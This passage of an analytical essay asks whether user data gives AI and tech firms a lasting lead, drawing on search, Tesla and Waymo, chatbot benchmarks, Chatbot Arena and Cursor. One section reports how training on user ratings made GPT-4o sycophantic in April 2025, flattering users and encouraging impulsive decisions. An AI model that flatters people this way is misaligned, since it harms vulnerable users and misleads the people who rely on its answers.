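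One group only had to choose a default search engine. Just 1.2 percent of the Google users in that group picked Bing, so nearly all of them preferred Google, or believed they did, and weren't staying just because changing a setting was too much trouble.

The researchers offered a second group money to use the other engine for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. When offered $10, 58 percent of Google users switched, and a third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing. Of those who stayed, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. They had therefore believed that Google was much better partly because they had never tried Bing.

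The researchers offered the third group $10 to change their default search engine for two days and did not intervene after that. Of the Google users who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. Asked why they had stayed, 38 percent of these users said they preferred Bing, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they are using.

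They also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to try it, by having the browser extension reverse the order of the ordinary results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, and the sample was too small to rule out either no effect or a fall of about 9 points. Google's own experiments, which the court cited, likewise suggested that Google could let its quality fall considerably without losing much revenue.

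Allcott and colleagues used these findings to simulate how several changes would affect the market, allowing for the effect of users on data and of data on quality. The market shares below cover only Google and Bing on US desktops.

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing receives Google's user data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs about quality | 75.7% |
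| The same, and Bing receives Google's user data | 75.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% |

Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most users, but many of them would be stuck with an engine they disliked, which the researchers estimate would cost $73 per person per year. Letting people try Bing first and then choose would have almost no such cost. Sharing Google's data with Bing would change very little, because the data would improve Bing only slightly and most Google users would never notice. Feedback from data strengthens the effect of the other changes by only about 1 percent, a loop gain of roughly 0.01. When the researchers assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, the effect of sharing data grew but was still minor.

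However, these simulations hold the companies' investment fixed. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a challenger without user data gives up trying to improve. If that happens in practice, sharing data might help challengers more over ten years than the simulations suggest, especially companies not yet in the market. The simulations are better evidence of how much Google's data would help Bing as it is now.

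Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search but probably not enough. They note that Google's share of about 90 percent barely changed after Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and, in February 2023, added ChatGPT to Bing. They suggest this as a test of whether algorithms or data matter more. But one would expect the same outcome if habit and defaults were the main obstacle, because people who never open Bing can't discover that it has improved.

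### Making Google share its data

In September 2025, as a remedy in the American case, Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some of the data in its search index and some of its records of how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. To qualify, a company has to meet data-security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete with Google. Both conventional search engines and AI companies whose chatbots search the web can apply. Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default positions, though not for exclusive ones. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department also appealed the following month.

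The European Union already had a rule of this kind in its Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. Since March 2024, the Act has obliged Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google first offered quarterly releases of data that was four and a half months old on average. The data included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months.

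Google presented this threshold as protection for users' privacy, but it removed the queries that small search engines needed most. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) found that Google's method deleted between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries, and that hardly any company took up Google's offer of the data. Although the file contained around 30 billion rows a quarter for the whole European Economic Area, a company that received it could still learn little about rare queries. In the experiment at Cliqz, once the company used a fifth of the data it already had, more data on popular queries made almost no difference.

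The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and issued a binding decision on 16 July. Google must now share the kinds of data it uses to improve its search service, including queries, the links users saw and what they did with them. It must remove names, account details and exact times, and leave out queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long. Every user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Under these rules, a query that only one person has ever typed may stay in the data if it consists of common words.

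Companies whose AI chatbots have a search function can receive the data, which Google had tried to prevent. An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data and every year after that. Google may charge roughly what the sharing costs it, plus a limited return on the capital involved.

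The conditions also limit how useful the data is for AI in general. Recipients may use it only to improve their search services, and the European Commission forbids them to train general-purpose AI models on it. A chatbot company could use the data to find better web pages for its model to read, but not to make the model itself more capable. Each recipient gets access for at most five years, with a delay of at least a week. The Commission intends these limits to encourage recipients to build their own search technology instead of copying Google's results.

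On the day of the decision, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reported. Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court on 29 September. It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends it, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

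The two sets of findings on search suggest that a small engine in Cliqz's former position could improve its answers to rare queries considerably, while Bing would gain much less from the shared data. Neither would take many users from Google unless people had a reason to try it, which the sharing order does not give them. Chatbots may be better placed because people already visit them for other reasons.

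### From clicks to office work

The loop gain of 0.01 does not apply directly to AI agents. A click takes a second, costs the user nothing and means much the same thing whoever makes it. When an accountant corrects an AI agent's bookkeeping entry, the company pays for the accountant's time, and a month of bookkeeping may produce only a dozen corrections. Some mistakes are found only in an audit a year later. For most jobs, AI developers therefore probably have so little data that each doubling still makes a noticeable difference, which puts them closer to Cliqz's position than to Bing's.

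A trace also contains more information than a click and may include the reason for a correction. But search engines rely heavily on different people typing the same or nearly the same words, whereas two companies' accounts are never identical. The studies of search mostly measure repeated searches for a single query, so they provide little evidence about how well a model could apply one company's correction to another company's books.

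Customers for agents would probably also respond more strongly to quality than search users do. Search is free and a poor result wastes a few seconds, while a bookkeeping error can get a company fined. A company that pays for an agent has good reason to compare it with others, though it may still accept whichever one comes with its existing office software. Both halves of the loop were weak in the comparison of Google with Bing, but they could therefore be considerably stronger for agents.

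Compulsory sharing would be harder to arrange than in search. A search record is only a few words and some clicks, yet the Commission's reasoning on how to share such records safely takes up more than 300 pages. The record of a bookkeeping job may contain customers' names, prices, salaries and reasons for payments. Removing everything that could identify the company might also remove what another developer's model would need to learn from the correction, much as Google's 30-user threshold removed the rare queries.

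## Driverless cars: Tesla's fleet data against Waymo's smaller fleet

Search engines all learn from much the same kind of data, records of queries and clicks, so studies of search mostly measure the benefit of having more of it. Driverless cars are a better test of whether the kind of data matters too. Tesla has sold millions of cars that can send it recordings from the road, while Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a few thousand robotaxis. Having the most machines in use had not put Tesla ahead by late 2026. Waymo still had a very large lead in driving with nobody at the wheel, although Tesla was growing quickly from a small base.

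### What the cars record

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Most Teslas have eight cameras and also log speed, steering and pedal use. Uploading all of this from millions of cars would be impractical and mostly pointless, so a car saves a short clip when it detects one of a set of preset conditions, called triggers. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, told a computer vision conference in 2021 that his team had written 221 triggers. One fired when radar and camera readings of what was ahead didn't match, and another when the driver braked hard although the software detected no vehicle in the way. Tesla also ran new software in "shadow mode", in which it made predictions without controlling the car, and collected clips of its mistakes. Engineers trained the next version on the clips,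 sent it out to the cars and repeated the process.

A Waymo car carries radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, so the car has a map of where lanes and traffic lights should be. The company also replays real scenes in simulation and varies them. If a cyclist once swerved around a parked van, engineers can make the cyclist swerve later or faster, as many times as they like. Waymo can therefore get a lot of practice from one unusual event, even with a small fleet.

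### Miles with nobody at the wheel

Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars by the end of September 2026, and 1.74 million customers had FSD, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (Su, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results. Owners had driven about 100 million miles with it in nine EU countries alone. Tesla's robotaxis had driven far fewer miles without a person supervising in the car. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. It was close to 2 million by the end of that month, according to Su.

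Paying passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by July, but only 380,000 of those miles were without a human monitor aboard, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides without a supervisor, IT之家 reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线* (2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida. Tesla was still using safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area when it published its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

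Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its fleet is tiny compared with Tesla's. Bloomberg's estimates by city add up to at least 3,600 Waymo cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By September, Waymo was serving 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

California's regulator publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September, about 17 times as far as Tesla's robotaxis had ever driven unsupervised anywhere. Almost half of those miles were without a passenger, so mileage overstates the cars' paid work. Waymo's remote staff helped the cars about once every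 200 miles.

### Comparing their safety

Waymo says its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that anyone can download, and researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The comparison still depends on judgement. For example, Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because many people never report minor crashes.

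The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, although they had driven little there.

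The IIHS could not do the same for Tesla or any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Tesla announces totals, but they are still too small to show much about safety. In July its AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, an average driver would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and a roughly one in four chance of having none. Serious crashes are much rarer, at about one every five million miles.

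Later reports don't settle the comparison either. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* explains that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, and that the two that injured people happened in tests with a driver aboard.

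Tesla has far more data on supervised driving, and claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and calculates that crashes have lately risen faster than miles driven. Both figures measure the driver and the software together. A low crash rate could mean that the software drives well or that owners take over in time, so it doesn't show how the car would do alone. Outsiders can't easily check individual cases because the federal records are heavily redacted, a problem Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

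### Why the larger fleet was behind

One explanation is that most of Tesla's data doesn't show what the car would have done without a human driver. If an owner grabs the wheel as the car approaches a cyclist, the clip shows that the owner was worried, but not whether the car would have stopped. A Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat has to handle the cyclist itself, so its record includes the result. If only miles with nobody in the driver's seat count, Waymo had well over a hundred times as much data as Tesla, and the company with the most data did lead.

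Waymo can't have got ahead that way, though, because it had to build a car that was safe enough to drive alone before it could collect any driverless miles. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened to the public in Phoenix only in 2020. Like Google's search engine, Waymo began with a better method.

There is also little sign that Waymo's growing mileage is still making its cars much safer. Waymo reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and the same reduction at 271 million. One reason may be that other people now cause many of the remaining crashes. About half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. More data won't do much to stop people from driving into a Waymo.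 If the company is near a minimum error rate, a follower has a chance to catch up. However, Waymo has also moved into new areas, so a steady average could hide improvement on familiar streets. In California, its collisions per million miles fell last quarter to the lowest level in the seven quarters that Hubbard examined.

Waymo's sensors may matter as much as its data. Its lidar measures distance directly, whereas Tesla's software has to estimate it from camera images. More video can improve those estimates, but it can't restore something the camera never picked up, such as a dark object on an unlit road. Detailed maps also make Waymo's task easier. Because the companies differ in sensors, maps and data, their ranking can't show how much each contributed, and Tesla's data might have been enough to put it ahead if its cars had carried lidar.

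Money is a less convincing explanation. Alphabet has supported Waymo for years, but Tesla also spends heavily. It spent $2.8 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 and $4.7 billion on capital investment, though these sums also cover factories, batteries and humanoid robots.

Driverless mileage also partly reflects how willing a company is to take risks. Two companies with equally good software would report very different totals if one kept its supervisors for another year. But Tesla's slow start does not look like a choice, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2025 that the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. Companies also need permission from regulators, and they can lose it. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, and General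 Motors later abandoned robotaxis. Overtaking a cautious leader by releasing a worse product sooner, as Patel imagined for AI models, is much riskier when the product's mistakes can kill people.

Tesla's larger fleet should help most with rare events. Another hour on an empty motorway does almost nothing to improve the software, but millions of cars will encounter far more fallen ladders and wrong-way drivers than a few thousand will. Those events are hard to find, however. If the software mistakes a ladder for a shadow with high confidence and the driver steers around it calmly, the car may not trigger an upload, in which case Tesla never sees the clip.

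Waymo responds by simulating variations of the rare events it does see. Reed's objection that an AI in a simulator can't tell whether it is improving is weaker for driving than it would be for management consulting, because a collision is easy to recognise and Waymo can compare its simulator with hundreds of millions of real miles.

No single explanation accounts for the ranking. Waymo's early lead probably came mostly from its sensors, maps and long head start. Tesla's much larger fleet did not make up for these advantages, partly because the two companies' cars record different data. The case is good evidence against the view that the company with the most machines wins, but much weaker evidence that data volume is worthless.

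### Why Tesla might still catch up

Tesla's approach could be much cheaper to expand once it works. Its customers buy the cars and pay for FSD, so they pay for most of the data collection, whereas Waymo has to equip and run its own fleet. Tesla's Texas factory has the capacity to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, over 30 times Bloomberg's minimum estimate for Waymo's whole fleet, although Tesla warns that capacity is not the same as production. On an October 2025 investor call transcribed by AlphaStreet, Musk said that millions of cars already on the road could become fully self-driving with a software update.

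The growth figures partly support this view. Tesla's robotaxis drove roughly 250,000 unsupervised miles a week in September, while Waymo averaged about 4 million a week in the second quarter. Su reports that Tesla's weekly mileage was growing by at least 10 percent a week. If it kept growing at that rate, Tesla would reach 4 million a week around April 2027. But such fast growth from a low starting point rarely lasts, and Fort Worth was Tesla's first new city in three months.

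The software update may also reach fewer cars than Musk suggested. In December he said that a hardware flaw left the chip in about 4 million older Teslas with an eighth of the newer chip's memory bandwidth, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas in a single week in October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, so the need for maps is evidently not slowing its expansion much.

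If Tesla overtakes Waymo, it will suggest that a large store of data can have little value for years and then become very valuable once the product is good enough to use without supervision.

### Supervised and unsupervised agents

AI agents are also moving from supervised to unsupervised work. An accountant who approves each of an agent's entries before it goes into the books is like a Tesla owner with both hands near the wheel. The developer learns what the accountant changed, but not whether the agent would have noticed its own mistake later. If the agent closes the whole month's books unsupervised, the developer can learn whether the accounts balanced and the auditor accepted them, as long as the customer shares the result. The number of users would therefore be a poor guide to which developer had the better data.

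Some information may never be recorded. If the finance director explained the treatment of the Polish vans over lunch, the agent's traces contain the entries but not the reason for them. Collecting a million similar traces from other companies would not help, just as more video does not show what the camera did not record. A smaller developer whose agent can read the contracts and ask the finance director questions might learn more from a hundred customers than a larger developer learns from a million such traces.

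A robotaxi company also usually knows within the hour whether a trip went well. In office work, a mistake may not be found until an audit, so the developer of the most used agent could collect an enormous number of traces and still be unable to tell which ones are worth learning from.

In one respect, though, the developer of the most used agent has a better chance than Tesla had. A bookkeeping mistake is usually easy to reverse, so customers can let an agent work alone long before it is as reliable as a robotaxi has to be. Its developer could therefore begin learning from completed jobs while the agent still has a lot of room to improve.

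## Consumer chatbots: whether the most used model became the best

Chatbots are a closer test than search or driving, because the companies that run them are frontier developers and can train their main models on what people type. OpenAI's ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since its release in November 2022, and its audience has grown about tenfold since late 2023. OpenAI has also had the most capable model for most of that time, but its lead in capability has not grown with its audience. Rivals have caught up several times, usually within months.

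### Users and capability since 2023

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. The ECI excludes leaderboards based on users' votes, so a chatbot's popularity does not directly raise its score.

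OpenAI announces user numbers only occasionally. Willison (2024) recorded 200 million weekly users in August 2024, double the November 2023 figure. Search Engine Land, Willison (2025) and WeRSM give the next few counts, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported 900 million in February 2026. ChatGPT approached a billion in mid-2026, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Google and Meta count monthly users instead, which makes their chatbots look more popular by comparison. Anthropic publishes no regular count for Claude, but outside estimates in 2025 were in the tens of millions of users a month.

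The ECI scores in the table are for each company's best model released by the end of the month. The last row uses scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Date | ChatGPT users (weekly) | Other chatbots' users (monthly) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | 100m | – | 126 | 115 | 121 | 114 |
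| Aug 2024 | 200m | Meta AI 400m | 129 | 127 | 130 | 129 |
| Dec 2024 | 300m | Meta AI 600m | 143 | 135 | 134 | 129 |
| Mar 2025 | 500m | Gemini 350m | 143 | 145 | 142 | 129 |
| Aug 2025 | 700m | Gemini 450m, Meta AI 1bn | 150 | 146 | 144 | 133 |
| Oct 2025 | 800m | Gemini 650m | 150 | 146 | 147 | 133 |
| Feb 2026 | 900m | Gemini 750m | 156 | 155 | 155 | 133 |
| Jun 2026 | nearly 1bn | – | 162 | 155 | 162 | 153 |
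| Autumn 2026 | over 1bn | – | 166 | – | 164 | – |

An OpenAI model led Epoch AI's dated scores for about four-fifths of the time between March 2023 and the end of August 2026. But GPT-4 led for roughly a year, by far the longest of any single model, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In November 2023 OpenAI was five points ahead of Anthropic, or about ten months of progress at the pace of the time. In February 2026 it was about one point ahead, or one month at the faster pace since then. The gap widened again to nearly six points in April, and Anthropic closed it within seven weeks. Anthropic led in June, but by so little that an earlier version of Epoch's data puts OpenAI ahead.

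This is roughly what one would expect if the loop gain were below 1. OpenAI moved ahead when it had something new, such as o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its advantage then faded while its audience kept growing.

Meta is the clearest counterexample to the idea that having more users leads to a more capable model. It put Meta AI inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month. Its best model that summer scored 133, which was 17 points below OpenAI's best. The Chinese company DeepSeek had few chatbot users when it released a model in January 2025 that scored within three points of OpenAI's o1.

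People seem to notice when a rival to ChatGPT improves. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose in late November 2025, just after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI. But ChatGPT kept growing.

By November 2026, which model led depended on the index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the same two models topped the ECI, but that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch gave them its own work to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on a benchmark of tasks from fields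 such as finance, law and chip design. Price matters too, because OpenAI's models were usually the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Fable took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its score, according to O’Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*.

### What a chat can teach

A chatbot's users leave several kinds of evidence about its answers. A few rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more rephrase their question, which suggests that the first answer missed the point and shows what they wanted. Others stop replying, which is harder to interpret because people leave both when they give up and when they have what they came for.

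Users' requests are useful to the developer even when nobody judges the answers, because they show what people want from an AI. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist summarised in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, found that 28 percent of conversations were about writing, 28 percent asked for guidance and 21 percent asked for information. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of active users in 2026 mainly wrote in a language other than English. A developer with only American customers would have trouble inventing realistic requests in Burmese or Uzbek.

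Chats rarely include outcomes. Someone who asks how to handle a dispute with a landlord seldom comes back to report who won. A month of bookkeeping is a better record in this respect, because it ends with accounts that either balance or don't. Chats should therefore be good for teaching a model what people ask for and how they like to be answered, but much less useful for teaching it to answer correctly.

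### Who may train on consumers' conversations

OpenAI trains on conversations from its free and individual paid plans unless the user turns this off in the settings or opens a temporary chat. Google also trains on Gemini chats from adults who leave their activity setting on, and human reviewers read some of them. Meta trains on what people ask Meta AI. Europeans have a legal right to object, but Meta gives most Americans no general way to opt out. Business accounts usually have separate terms.

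Anthropic used to be the exception because it did not train on consumers' chats unless they agreed, sent in feedback or wrote something that its safety systems flagged. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would begin training on new and resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless the account holder opted out. It would keep this data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic later extended the deadline for existing users to choose to 8 October. The notice they saw had the switch set to allow training by default.

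Two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held first place on the ECI for a total of about four months in 2024, under the old policy, so ordinary users' conversations can't have put them there. Anthropic changed the policy anyway, which suggests it thought it was missing something valuable. It said the data would help its models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning.

All four companies now train on chats by default or without asking, so the opt-outs probably barely change which company has the most data.

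### An experiment with unequal feedback

Outsiders can't see how much a developer gains from its own users' chats, but they can study a smaller source of user data, Chatbot Arena. On this public website, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers receive the prompts and votes involving their own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

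"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2 percent. Meta and Anthropic together received about 23 percent, which left a little over a third for the other 38 developers. These differences came mostly from how the site worked. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of the contests, while the small developer Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. The site had quietly retired 205 models, and it retired open-weight models more often. Some developers also tested many unreleased versions at once, and each version collected more prompts. Meta tested 27.

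To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena: none, 30 percent or 70 percent. An AI judge compared their answers with those of one of Meta's small models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
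|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, though most of the gain came from the first 30 percent. The copies trained on Arena data became better at pleasing the Arena's users but did slightly worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Part of the gain may have come from repeated prompts, since about 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

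The site's operators objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, and that a developer who submits fewer versions than a rival has chosen to do so and isn't being treated unfairly. The first objection is fair, although ArenaHard scores closely track the site's rankings. The experiment was also small, and because the total amount of training was fixed, the Arena data replaced other useful data. Several of the researchers disclosed in the paper that they work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

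Even so, Meta's experience fits the result. After testing its 27 versions, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It scored 133 on the ECI, while Google's best model at the time scored 145. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, more than how the model performs over a long and consequential task.

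### How ratings taught ChatGPT to flatter

Later that month, OpenAI followed its users' ratings too closely when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and people soon complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. The model praised users too much, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally or had poor mental health.

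OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model sycophantic. In the last stage of training, which uses RL, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

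OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and gave their reaction more weight than the experts' doubts.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the problem that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to its testers' impressions and block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

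ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the problem was not too few ratings. More ratings average out chance errors but don't correct a bias that users share. Suppose six people in ten prefer a flattering answer to a blunt and correct one. A developer might not detect that preference in twenty ratings, but it will in a hundred million, and training on them will make the model more flattering. The simple model of two developers assumed that more data always means fewer errors, which holds only if the data measures what the developer wants to improve.

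The same could happen to a workplace agent. A business owner who rates a bookkeeping agent by how low the tax bill looks will teach it to record every van as a running cost. An accountant's corrections are safer to learn from because they can be checked against published rules.

Having so many users helped OpenAI notice its mistake within days, while a developer with a thousand customers might have taken months. But its large audience has not kept its models easy to work with, even though one might expect a billion people's conversations to teach exactly that. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what its user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do to make its models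 nice to work with.

### Money and computing power

ChatGPT's users also bring in money. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI has revenue of $2 billion a month and about 50 million subscribers. If each subscriber paid the standard $20 a month, subscriptions would account for about half of that revenue. Around 94 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so OpenAI uses computing power to serve them in return for their data, attention and the chance that they will subscribe.

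When OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users, it said that the product improves as usage grows. The first improvements it listed were faster responses, higher reliability and stronger safety (quoted in Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*). Speed and reliability come mostly from chips and engineering, which fits the idea that usage improves the product by bringing in money better than the idea that it does so by supplying data.

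The gap between American and Chinese developers shows roughly how far ahead extra computing power puts a developer. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of about seven months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If computing power explains the whole gap, and each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, then a developer with twice as much as its rival would be one to two months ahead. Leads among the American companies have often been about that long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because Chinese developers also have few of ChatGPT's users to learn from. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng,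 said in 2024 that what held his company back was a shortage of advanced chips.

Money from chatbot users has not widened OpenAI's lead either. Its computing capacity rose more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, but it was no further ahead in 2025 because its rivals were also spending heavily, and much of their money came from sources other than chatbot users. Google could draw on profits from search advertising. Anthropic relied on investors and business customers. In February 2026 it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, more than half of OpenAI's, with a small fraction of the chat users.

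Meta had advertising profits too. In the summer of 2025 it set up a new AI laboratory and hired researchers from its competitors at very high pay. The following April it released Muse Spark, which scored 153, 20 points more than Meta's best model a year earlier. Meta AI already had a billion users before the jump, so the new researchers and the money behind them are a much better explanation for it.

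Chat data has not produced a runaway leader in general capability, despite plenty of opportunity. This doesn't prove that chat data is worthless, since OpenAI led for most of the period and the ECI may miss improvements in everyday conversation, where chat data should help most. But with its computing power and research talent, OpenAI would probably have led for much of that time anyway.

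## Cursor: a coding tool that trained a model on its users' work

Programmers leave better evidence than chatbot users about whether an AI did its job, because they keep its code, change it or throw it away, often within the hour. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, began by offering models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and later used this evidence to train its own. By May 2026 Cursor's own model was close behind those companies' models in an independent test of coding agents and cost far less to use. A month later SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, the start-up Anysphere, for $60 billion.

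### A tool that depended on its rivals

Cursor first learned from its users with Tab, a model that guesses a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it, and either response takes almost no effort, like clicking a search result. Tab runs every time a user types or moves the cursor and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

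Cursor trained Tab on these responses with RL. If the training gave the model three points for an accepted suggestion, took away one for a rejected one and gave nothing for making no suggestion, the model would score best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was better than one in four. The version that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted only about 1 percent more suggestions in total, so Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

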